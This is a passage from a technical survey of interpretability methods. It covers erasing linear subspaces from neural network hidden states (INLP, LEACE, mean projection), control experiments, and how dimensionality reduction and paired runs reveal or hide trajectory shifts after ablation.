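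Jiang gives the example of a state that holds a variable y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. Since y is still in the state either way, you can't tell from either result whether the network needs it.

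The example doesn't apply to most probes, because they penalize large weights. With two identical copies, such a probe would use both equally, so removing its direction, (1, 1), would delete both. But the theorem in *LEACE* gives a more general reason why a new probe can still work. With two classes, a linear probe can beat a constant guess whenever the class means differ. Removing a direction makes the means equal only if that direction is exactly parallel to the difference between them. A probe's direction usually isn't, because training also adjusts it to cancel noise. How well the new probe does depends on how noisy the remaining difference is, and in Jiang's networks it evidently wasn't very noisy.

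### Iterative nullspace projection

If removing one direction isn't enough, the next step is to remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method meant to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of states that its weight matrix maps to zero, so the classifier gives them all the same output.

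1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project its row space out of every state, which moves the states into its nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and project out its row space as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new classifier sees only states that lack the earlier directions, so its row space is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The whole procedure therefore comes down to one subtraction, which *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes in a form equivalent to

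h′ = h − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)h

where Rᵢ projects onto the row space of classifier i. The refit check comes free, since every round begins with a new probe.

To test whether BERT relies on a grammatical property, *Amnesic Probing* used INLP to remove that property from the model's final hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words. Any large edit harms predictions somewhat, so as a control it also removed the same number of random directions. With the words visible in the input, the intact model predicted about 94% of them correctly.

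| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt performance, so BERT doesn't seem to use it at this point in the network. BERT does seem to use coarse part of speech, because removing it lowered performance by about 32 points, compared with less than 5 for the random control.

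Removing a property can also remove other information that correlates with it. To test for this, *Amnesic Probing* gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer to use them. If the lost accuracy returns, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy returned completely for coarse part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information as well.

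### Why large removals destroy everything

The last column of the table is unrelated to grammar, but it falls from 94% to 12% as more directions are removed. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30 to carry any information. Features overlap, so removing even random directions takes a little from each of them. Every projection also shortens the state, which eventually goes to zero if the steps continue (*Shielded Representations*, 2023).

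INLP often falls in this range because it needs so many directions. *LEACE* reports that, for 18 part-of-speech tags, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's states, while the LEACE method removed 17. After INLP, a new classifier still did better than guessing the most common tag. For gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

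Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Removing grammatical relations cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 9% with INLP, but only to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE. New probes performed close to chance in every case, so most of the damage from INLP probably had little to do with grammatical relations.

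In two of the three experiments, INLP also did less harm than its random control, which would normally mean there is no evidence that the model uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than their controls every time. The comparison is a little unfair to INLP, though, because for grammatical relations the control removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional state, which leaves nothing. INLP's 779 directions must have been partly redundant, since the model did slightly better after INLP than after the control.

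The removal method and the control can change which layer looks most important. *LEACE* compared two methods, INLP and LEACE, for removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE did the most at layer 11. *Amnesic Probing* had also used INLP, but after it subtracted the damage caused by the random control, the remaining damage peaked at layer 11.

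### Matching the variance as well

A control that removes the right number of dimensions can still be unfair, because states vary much more along some directions than others. Removing a direction that accounts for a third of the variance changes the states far more than removing a typical random one. Jiang therefore added an energy-matched control, drawing 10,000 random directions and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, within 20% if possible. Removing these reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the harm from removing the probe's direction didn't come from the amount of variance alone. The match may have been loose in places, because most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a random direction, few random directions come close to that, and the procedure accepts a wider range when it can't find 200 within 20%.

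Removing a probe's direction can also change the state too little to test anything. Before training a probe, people usually rescale each number in the state to have the same spread, and they must undo this to get a direction in the original space. Suppose one number varies by about 0.01, another by about 10, and the probe gives them equal weight after rescaling. In the original space the weights are 100 and 0.1, so the direction points almost entirely along a number that hardly changes, and removing it does almost nothing. In a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on Parity, the state varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

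The right control depends on what the experiment removes. Li and Subramani remove attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so their control removes the same number of each at random. In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) study robot-control models. They remove the four dimensions in which a probe can read the type of movement, and in separate runs they remove four random dimensions. That design is sound, but a caption labels some of the paper's numbers "illustrative pending verification", so its results can't count as evidence yet.

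### Full erasure reverses the result

Instead of removing a single direction, Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions at the layer where the variable first became readable. The relative drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses. If a network falls from 100% to 55% on a task where guessing gives 50%, its relative drop is 0.9.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
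|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96* | 0.66 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 ± 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100* | 0.86 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Parity, GRU | 100* | 0.65 | 0.78 ± 0.40 | 0.02 |
| S₃, transformer | 96* | 0.19 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.04 |
| S₃, Mamba | 97* | 0.22 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.02 |
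| S₃, LSTM | 100* | 0.56 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.00 |
| S₃, GRU | 100* | 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |

The values are averages over four seeds, and ± gives the standard deviation. Guessing gives 0.50 on Parity and 0.17 on S₃. An asterisk marks cases that hit the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance.

With INLP, nine of the ten cases lost between 78 and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Removing only one direction had reduced accuracy by between 0 and 4.9% on these two tasks, which suggested that the networks didn't need the variable. However, an appendix gives much larger figures for Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the single-direction effect is unclear.

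These numbers are strong evidence that the networks rely on the directions INLP found, but weaker evidence that the networks need the *variable*, because the erasure was complete in only three of the ten cases. For example, the LSTM on Parity lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy, but the removal failed the refit check by Jiang's standard because a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy.

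Among the three completed cases, the two with Mamba-2 lost nearly all their performance. Mamba on Parity is the exception, and its results vary widely across seeds. For one seed, INLP finished after removing only 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, and the network's accuracy didn't fall. Either parity remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the probe missed a weak signal that the network could still use.

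The experiments also omit an easier option, which is to remove only the direction between the two class means. Parity has two classes, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, this would hide parity from every linear probe, at least on the fitting data. Removing one direction may therefore have failed because it was the probe's direction, rather than because one direction is too few. Testing mean projection or LEACE on the same networks would settle this, and either method would do much less collateral damage than removing 100 of the 128 dimensions.

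On Dyck-2, removing even 100 random directions causes relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64, so Jiang compares removals of 32 directions instead. Removing the 32 tested directions caused relative drops of 0.83 in the transformer and 0.56 and 0.67 in the two Mamba designs, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. The results for the LSTM and GRU are less clear because removing random directions caused relative drops of 0.28 and 0.14 in those models.

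Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional states. On Parity, the relative drops were 0.71 ± 0.35 for Pythia and 0.89 ± 0.19 for Mamba, against about 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. On Dyck-2, removing random directions alone caused a drop of 0.42 for Pythia. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. That may be right, but the BERT results suggest that INLP also deletes unrelated information, in which case the drops would overstate how much the variable matters.

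### The most readable layer is often not the most fragile

Ablating only the layer where a probe decodes the variable best can miss the main effect. This would have happened on Dyck-2 in all three pretrained models that Jiang tested by removing only the probe's direction, one layer at a time.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
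| Pythia-160M (layers 0–11) | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30 ± 19% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0–23) | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21 ± 23% |
| Mamba-130M (layers 0–23) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46 ± 20% |

This is plausibly because a variable is easiest to read in layers where many directions carry it, so losing one direction matters least there. The exact layers are uncertain because results vary a lot between seeds. The pattern is specific to Dyck-2. In Pythia-160M on Parity and S₃, both peaks were at the last layer, though the drops there were under 4%. The sweep removed single directions, so it measures how fragile each layer is, not whether the model needs the variable there.

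On Dyck-2, the small networks had perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so which one was chosen as best depended on the seed. With some Mamba seeds it was layer 2, where the ablation reduced performance by 12 to 14%, and with others it was layer 3, where the ablation did not reduce it. Averaging these results would make a difference between layers look like a difference between seeds. Jiang solves this by taking the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

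Jiang used activation patching on the pretrained Mamba, copying the state at layer 22, at the position where the model answers, into a run on a sequence with a different answer. This recovered 97.5% of the difference in the answer's score on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2. The state at that position therefore almost determines the answer, even though single-direction ablation suggested that no single direction in it matters much. But the patch replaced the whole state and only one more layer followed, so high recovery was likely, and the result doesn't help to find the subspace.

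### Traces that a linear probe can't see

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network trained on the same altered vectors still got 85%.

For example, suppose a number in the network's internal state is 0 for singular nouns and either +1 or −1, equally often, for plural ones. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a linear probe trained on this number makes the same guess for every noun. But a layer can separate the classes perfectly by taking the number's absolute value, and a transformer's feed-forward blocks can compute functions like that.

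Jiang also trained small neural networks as probes, and at the layers that mattered they beat the linear probes by at most 0.75 percentage points. This comparison used intact states, where the linear probes were already almost perfect, so it doesn't show what remains after erasure.

There is no general way to remove nonlinear traces. *Shielded Representations* trains a nonlinear probe and uses its gradients to move each state to a point where that probe can't separate the classes, without shrinking the states. But another nonlinear probe may still recover the variable, as happened in earlier work that Jiang cites. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier while keeping the rest of the state intact, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the state could hold the concept in encrypted form.

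A careful refit check includes training a small nonlinear probe as well as a linear one. If the nonlinear probe succeeds and the network still does the task, the ablation hasn't shown that the network can do so without the information.

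## Turning hidden states into trajectories and embedding them

Once a refit check shows that the information is gone, the next step is to compare the later hidden states with those of the intact network. These states form a trajectory through thousands of dimensions, which people usually reduce to two or three so they can plot it. The plot depends on which states they record, which map they use to reduce the dimensions, and which runs they use to fit that map.

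### Recording the path

*Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a path through the layers *vertical* and a path along the tokens at one layer *horizontal*. Each layer has its own weights, so every step of a vertical path follows a different rule, while a horizontal path passes through the same weights at every step.

Studies of vertical paths often record only the last token of the prompt, because the model uses that token's final state to predict the next token. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this in the 24-layer version of GPT-2, so each path has 24 points of 1,024 numbers each. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) does it in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, recording the residual stream before attention and before the feed-forward block in each of the 32 layers, which gives 64 points. If an ablation mainly affects an earlier token, the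 last token's path doesn't show the effect until attention carries it to the last token.

For a horizontal path, the experimenter also has to choose the step size. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the state moves orders of magnitude further from one sentence to the next than from one token to the next, and attributes the small movements mainly to syntax. It also discards the smallest jumps to get cleaner paths. That would be a bad idea after an ablation, because the filter would delete the small jumps a network makes when it stalls.

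*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan et al., 2026) records one hidden state per sentence, at the last token. Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence separated the stages of reasoning less clearly and was worse at predicting the next step. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If an ablation shifts one token's state by +2 along some direction and the next token's by −2, the average doesn't change.

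Vertical paths align automatically because every run goes through the same layers. Horizontal paths usually differ in length. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) aligns them at the boundary between the prompt and the model's own text, but later points may still be mismatched. For example, if the ablated model begins by restating the question, its tenth sentence may correspond to the intact model's sixth.

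One remedy is to measure position as a percentage of the run. Another is dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two runs until they match as closely as possible. Both remove differences in pace, so they hide the effect of an ablation that mainly slows the network down.

The last choice is how to normalise the states. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post on GPT-2 and LLaMA, found that the first token's state is far longer than the others in the middle layers, and that states grow longer with depth. These differences can hide other structure in a plot, so the post often leaves out the first token or scales every state to length one. But scaling also hides the effect of an ablation that only shortens a state. For example, (6, 8, 0) and (3, 4, 0) both become (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projection ablation shortens every state it changes, so the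 lengths are worth reporting separately.

Another common normalisation subtracts each number's mean and divides by its spread. The means and spreads should come from the intact runs and be used for both conditions, because using a separate mean for each condition would remove any constant shift between them.

### What each map preserves

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** keeps the directions along which the states vary most. It is linear, so straight paths stay straight and the same shift looks the same wherever it happens. It also never increases distances, so two points that are far apart on the plot are far apart in the full space, but two points that look close may not be. In the reasoning paths studied in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, 40 components captured only about half of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot would show even less.

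**An autoencoder** is a neural network trained to compress each state into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. It can follow curved surfaces, which PCA can't, but it may stretch some regions and compress others, so equal lengths in a plot of those numbers may not represent equal distances in the full space. Fernando and Guitchounts trained one that compressed each state to two numbers. In the resulting plot, the average path curved at first, then straightened and took longer steps. They also measured the steps in the full space, where they grew fastest in the last third of the model, so the autoencoder's distortion doesn't explain the acceleration. The evidence for the straightening comes only from the plot. The early curve is the least reliable part of the path because the autoencoder reconstructed the earliest layers worst.

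**t-SNE and UMAP** are designed to keep neighbours together. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to reproduce those probabilities. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph. Both are good at revealing groups, but the sizes of the groups and the gaps between them mean little. Either layout can also split a continuous path, so that it appears to jump.

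In one of the blog post's UMAP pictures of what LLaMA's attention and feed-forward blocks write, two outlying points landed almost on top of each other even though they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. The position of a single point is therefore not reliable. Fitting the map to 500,000 points instead of 100,000 nearly always produced outliers that squeezed the rest into a small cluster, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't fix this. The separation between attention outputs and feed-forward outputs is believable because it appeared in every run and in PCA as well.

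Researchers designed **PHATE** to plot gradual biological processes, such as cells developing into different types. It also starts from a graph of neighbours, but it compares points by where a random walk of several steps from each one is likely to end. This preserves continuous paths and branches better than t-SNE does, which makes PHATE well suited to trajectories. Longer walks smooth away more detail and could erase the brief detour that an ablation causes.

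**CEBRA** is a neuroscience method designed to learn from labels and produce maps that are consistent across recording sessions. It trains an encoder with a contrastive loss, like the one Saha and colleagues use on minimal pairs. It pairs two states if they are close in time or if the animal was doing the same thing in both. Harrasse and colleagues pair neighbouring sentences from the same solution, and push apart the embeddings of sentences that are far apart in the text or belong to different problems.

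Training on labels can add structure to the map. A map trained with time as the label will tend to show smooth paths because its training rewards smoothness. A map trained on the label "ablated or intact" will separate the two conditions in its training data even if they hardly differ, so only runs held out from training can show a real difference.

### A shift the picture can't show

Suppose an intact network passes through the states (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0), and an ablation shifts all of them by (0, 0, 5). The ablated path is (1, 0, 5), (2, 1, 5), (3, 3, 5). If the map keeps only dimensions 1 and 2, the two paths look identical, even though the shift is longer than the entire intact path.

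This is why a picture needs measurements from the full space beside it. Write h for the intact states and h′ for the ablated ones:

- *Distance to the baseline path* is ‖h′ₜ − hₜ‖, the length of the difference at each step. Here it is always 5.
- *Speed* is ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖, the length of each step. Here it is 1.41 and then 2.24, in both runs.
- *Curvature* can be the angle between one step and the next. Here it is about 18°, again in both.
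- *Time to return* is the number of steps until the distance falls below a threshold and stays there. Here the path never returns.

Like the picture, speed and curvature don't show this shift at all, because a constant shift doesn't change any of the steps. They would show an ablation that makes the trajectory move faster or bend more. With PCA, the squared distance splits exactly into a part on the map and a part off it, here 0 and 25. Printing the off-map part under the picture takes one line.

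The threshold for "returned" should come from ordinary variation, such as the distance between two intact runs on paraphrases of the same prompt. It is best to report the distance both in absolute terms and relative to the length of the state. In a residual stream, a shift remains until some layer writes its opposite, while the state grows. If the state's length goes from 10 to 50, an untouched shift of 5 falls from 50% of the length to 10%, which looks like recovery although nothing has corrected it. The relative distance is still meaningful because most transformers rescale the state before each layer reads it, so the same shift has less influence later on.

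*Dynamical similarity analysis* compares the rules that generate two paths instead of the paths themselves. It joins each state to a few earlier ones and fits a matrix that predicts the next such combination from the current one. Doing this for the intact and the ablated runs gives two matrices, A and B, and the score is

min over C of ‖A − CBCᵀ‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Two networks that circle at the same rate in different planes score close to zero, even if the circles are far apart. A low score therefore says that the two networks move alike, and nothing about whether they are in the same place. The method also fits one rule to the whole path. That is reasonable along tokens or steps in an environment, but doubtful along layers, where the weights change at every step.

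### Which runs to fit the map to

Whether a shift appears can depend on the runs used to fit the map. Suppose that across intact runs the states have a variance of 9 along dimension 1, 4 along dimension 2 and 0 along dimension 3, and that the ablated runs vary in the same way but sit 5 units higher in dimension 3. A two-dimensional PCA then gives three different results.

| Runs used for fitting | Dimensions kept | The shift of 5 |
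|---|---|---|
| Intact runs only | 1 and 2 | Invisible |
| Equal numbers of intact and ablated runs | 1 and 3 | Visible, but dimension 2 is lost |
| Each condition separately | 1 and 2, both times | Invisible, since each fit subtracts its own mean |

In the pooled fit, half the runs are at 0 and half are at 5 in dimension 3, so its variance is 6.25, more than dimension 2's. If only one run in ten is ablated, that variance drops to 2.25 and the shift disappears from the map again. A pooled map therefore depends on how many runs of each kind went into it, and a drastic ablation can determine the axes and make ordinary variation look negligible.

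Separate fits are the worst choice for comparing positions. Even without the problem of the means, the axes of two fits can point in different directions, so "up" in one picture need not correspond to "up" in the other. Separate fits are useful for checking whether the conditions have similar shapes or need a similar number of dimensions.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* recommends fitting PCA once, reusing it for the other conditions and keeping the same axis limits, especially in ablation studies. Fitting on intact runs keeps the ablation from influencing the axes. The resulting map misses changes in directions that intact runs don't use, but the off-map distance captures them. Standard t-SNE can't be reused this way because it has no rule for placing new points on an existing map.

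### The path that all text shares

Much of the apparent structure in these pictures does not depend on the particular input. When Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and ran them through GPT-2, the paths formed a tight bundle around a common route. The cloud of states turns slightly at each layer, and these turns add up, so a plane that fits the first layer fits the last one badly. Sarfati and colleagues therefore computed a separate set of main directions for every layer.

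To find out how many directions matter, they kept only the K directions with the most variance after each layer and deleted the rest. With K = 256, a quarter of the total, the change in predictions was about 10% of the difference between predictions for unrelated inputs. This is better evidence than the share of variance those directions explain, because it measures the effect on the output. But the 10% is an average, which could hide much larger effects on a few texts, as in Xu's experiments.

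Sarfati and colleagues then tried to predict where a state would be several layers later. Their formula rotates the state into the current layer's main directions, scales each coordinate by the ratio of the later layer's spread to the current layer's, and rotates the result into the later layer's directions. The prediction error looks like random noise, and its variance grows by about 20% per layer. A linear classifier could hardly tell the predicted states from the real ones. Its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

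This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula forces the predicted cloud to have the same overall spread as the real one. The formula reproduces the cloud, but each path still differs from its prediction by the noise term. Sarfati and colleagues themselves suggest that the meaning of a text may lie in these individual differences. If so, anyone studying an ablation should subtract the average intact path at each layer before fitting a map, or the movement shared by all paths will take up the first few axes.

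The control experiments support the same conclusion. Strings of random tokens followed a route close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel. Resetting only layers 13 to 24 made the paths stop at layer 12 and scatter around that point. So training creates the common route, but the input doesn't have to be meaningful for a network to follow a very similar one.

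The pattern also held in Llama 2 7B. In Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, it held up to the last layer, where the prediction errors were much larger than expected. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is the cause. Another possible explanation worth ruling out is that the last saved state has already gone through a final rescaling, as in Pythia. In either case, a trajectory that changes abruptly at the last layer may not be an effect of the ablation.

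### Moving a state to a new place

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether a transformer's hidden state returns to its trajectory after being moved off it. They pooled the 64 recorded points from each of 1,000 text samples and found the first two principal components. Then they laid a grid over that plane, usually ten by ten, moved the model's state to each grid point at a chosen layer, and ran the remaining layers.

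Paths moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended up closer to the undisturbed path, and varied less, than paths moved at layers 0 or 31. The paper describes this as attractor-like, meaning that states in the network tend to return to their usual course. The abstract and discussion locate the effect in the "lower layers", which doesn't fit well with the poor recovery at layer 0 and good recovery at layer 23.

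There are simpler explanations for this pattern. At layer 31, the last of the 32, the network has almost no computation left in which to recover. The other problem is in how they built the new states:

new state = overall mean + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two components and (z₁, z₂) is the grid point. The formula uses nothing from the model's actual state, and it sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their averages over all samples and layers. The resulting state is probably very unusual for layer 0 and less unusual for the middle of the network, and this difference alone could produce better recovery in the middle layers.

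It's also unclear what "recovery" means in this test. Sarfati and colleagues found that even random tokens travel close to the common route, so a path can return to that route in two dimensions without regaining any of the content that the move deleted. Measuring the distance in all 4,096 dimensions would help distinguish a return to the route from a recovery of the content, as would moving the state only within the plane.

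The perturbation test used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that such large perturbations show how the model would respond to subtler changes, and propose adding noise or swapping in states from other inputs. For now, the experiment is weak evidence of self-correction in the middle layers, but it is a reason to look for it.

Another of their plots shows how a choice of axes can create a pattern. They plotted each number in the residual stream against its rate of change across layers, and counted 10.74 rotations on average. But any value that goes up and down tends to make loops on such a plot, because the point moves right while the value rises and left while it falls. Shuffling the order of the layers brought the count to about zero. That rules out this explanation for the loops only if they recalculated the rates of change after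 shuffling, which the paper doesn't specify.

### When the map changes the finding

Harrasse and colleagues studied how fine-tuning a language model for reasoning changes the trajectory of its hidden states. They recorded one state per sentence and compressed it with CEBRA. They then modeled the network as always being in one of a few *regimes*, each with its own linear rule for the next compressed state, and used a table of probabilities for switching from each regime to every other. They interpreted the regimes as stages of reasoning, such as checking a result or giving the final answer.

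A similar analysis of the same networks, using PCA instead of CEBRA, split the paths into more regimes, which were shorter. Keeping CEBRA but changing the method for fitting regimes gave too few. In some settings PCA predicted the next step about as well as CEBRA, so predictive accuracy can't always determine which set of regimes is right. The difference between base models and reasoning models also appeared with PCA, so it is more robust than any claim about how many regimes a model has.

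They also argue mathematically that CEBRA should predict better than PCA under a certain condition. The proof compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, which doesn't establish which error is smaller. The condition held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models, though they claim elsewhere that it held in all of them.

Training CEBRA on pairs of neighbouring sentences could itself make regimes look long-lived, so a more useful check is to retrain it on pairs that are not neighbours. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, retraining lowered the probability of staying in the same regime from 0.74 to 0.50 in the base model, but only from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning model. A good part of the base model's apparent persistence had therefore come from pairing neighbouring sentences. The reasoning model was still more likely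 than the base model to stay in the same regime in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

To test whether the regimes matter, they shuffle the regime labels inside the fitted model, which makes its predictions worse. They call this a "state-swap ablation", but it changes only the fitted model and removes no part of the network's hidden state, so it can't show that the network needs the regimes.

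A second test does intervene, nudging a base model's hidden states towards the transitions of its reasoning counterpart on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts at each problem, the nudged 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solved 60% of the failed GSM8K problems. But the baseline is zero only because the problems were chosen for those failures, and the model would probably have solved some of them in eight new attempts without the nudge. The results also lack a comparison with random nudges of the same size.

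The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of map. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fine-tuning appears to increase the number of regimes at layer 47 but not at layer 28, in the middle of the network. At layer 47, the 14-billion-parameter base model used 3.0 regimes and the reasoning model used 6.2. Averaged over the two layers, the figures are 4.75 and 6.3, which implies about 6.5 and 6.4 at layer 28 if both layers count equally.

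## Following the trajectory after an ablation

A trajectory can help to explain a behavioural score after an ablation only if both measurements come from the same runs.

### Paired runs

The joint design compares each ablated run with an intact run that is otherwise identical.

1. Run the intact network on an input and save its hidden states. Run it again with the same input and random seed, this time removing the candidate subspace.
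2. Repeat the ablated run with random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions and a similar variance.
3. Place all the runs on one map, fitted to intact runs, and measure the distance between each ablated run and its intact partner in the full space.
4. Find the step at which the ablated run diverges from its partner.
5. Score the behaviour in every single run.

The seed matters whenever the network samples its words or actions, because two runs with different seeds can drift apart by chance. A quick check is to run the intact network twice with the same input and seed. The distance between the two trajectories should be zero or very close to it. If it isn't, something other than the ablation is making runs differ.

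Identifying the moment of divergence requires a threshold, because almost any ablation changes the state a little as soon as it begins. One reasonable choice is to date the divergence to the first step at which the ablated run is further from its partner than 95% of the random-subspace runs are from theirs. But in a run of 1,000 steps, a random subspace will exceed that threshold at about 50 steps on average, so the distance should stay above the threshold for a while before it counts as a divergence.

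Scoring each run separately shows whether the runs that shift further are more likely to fail. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, but the successful runs shifted just as far as the failed ones, the size of the shift doesn't explain the failures. A shift that begins after the mistake can't have caused it either.

Agents need one more comparison because their actions change what they see next. Let x be what the intact agent sees at some step and x′ what the ablated agent sees at the same step. Write h for the intact network's state and h′ for the ablated network's. The difference between the runs then splits in two:

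h′(x′) − h(x) = [h′(x′) − h(x′)] + [h(x′) − h(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the ablation with the situation held fixed, and the second is the effect of being in a different situation. You can measure both by recording everything the ablated agent sees and replaying it to the intact network.

### Four outcomes

In this table, a trajectory "shifts" if it ends up further from its intact partner than the random-subspace runs do from theirs.

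| Behaviour | Trajectory | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Shifts | The network needs what the subspace holds. Or the ablation produced unusual states that later layers can't process. Or the agent failed for another reason and its new surroundings caused the shift. |
| Fails | Doesn't shift | The map or the distance missed a small change that matters a lot. Or the change happened at a layer, token or step that nobody recorded. |
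| Holds | Shifts | The shift is only the subtraction itself, and no later layer reads those directions. Or the network has another route to the answer. Or the task is too easy to reveal the damage. |
| Holds | Doesn't shift | The network doesn't use the subspace on these inputs. Or the ablation removed very little. Or later layers restored the content before the first recorded state. |

If the behaviour fails after an ablation but the trajectory doesn't appear to shift, the measurement must have missed a change, because the network computes its answer from its hidden states. Xu's experiments on the output matrix suggest that this can easily happen, since a movement that hardly changes the scores overall can still change which of two likely words ranks first.

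For the same reason, finding a shift alongside a failure adds little by itself. It's more useful to know where the ablated states went. If they are close to the intact network's states for other inputs, the network is probably treating one input as another. If they are unlike any states the intact network produces, the network may just be malfunctioning, and the shift would be much weaker evidence of what the subspace normally does.

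A trajectory can add the most information when the behaviour holds after an ablation, because the score alone then doesn't show what the ablation did. But the subtraction can also produce this outcome, where the behaviour holds and the trajectory shifts, more easily on its own than any other.

### Separating the subtraction from the response

Removing a subspace moves the hidden state, even if nothing later in the network reacts. In a transformer you can calculate exactly how much of a later shift comes from this, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Suppose an ablation removes Ph from the state h at one layer. At any later layer,

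total shift = −Ph + (change in what the layers in between wrote)

The first term is the mechanical shift, and the second is the network's response. The experimenter knows Ph, and can therefore compute the response by adding Ph to the total shift.

For example, suppose the state is (4, 1, 2) and the ablation sets the first number to zero, so the mechanical shift is (−4, 0, 0). Six layers later, the ablated state differs from the intact one by (−1, 0, 2). Subtracting the mechanical shift gives a response of (3, 0, 2). The later layers have restored three quarters of what the ablation removed, and they have also moved the state by 2 in a direction the ablation didn't change. The distance between the runs fell from 4 to about 2.2, which looks like a partial recovery and doesn't reveal the new movement.

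The restored part may be self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss. The new movement is often better evidence that later layers were using the subspace, but some of it will occur after any ablation, because the layers rescale the whole state before they read it. The new movement should therefore be compared with the movement that occurs after ablating random subspaces.

If the experimenter removes the subspace at several layers, each removal adds its own mechanical term. A recurrent network usually has no such running sum, so if the ablation happens at a single time step, the entire shift after that step is the network's response. If the ablation happens at every step, it is simplest to measure the shift only in directions outside the removed subspace.

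### Agents

An early version of the joint design comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained agents on three control tasks. In the main task, the agent pushes a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units.

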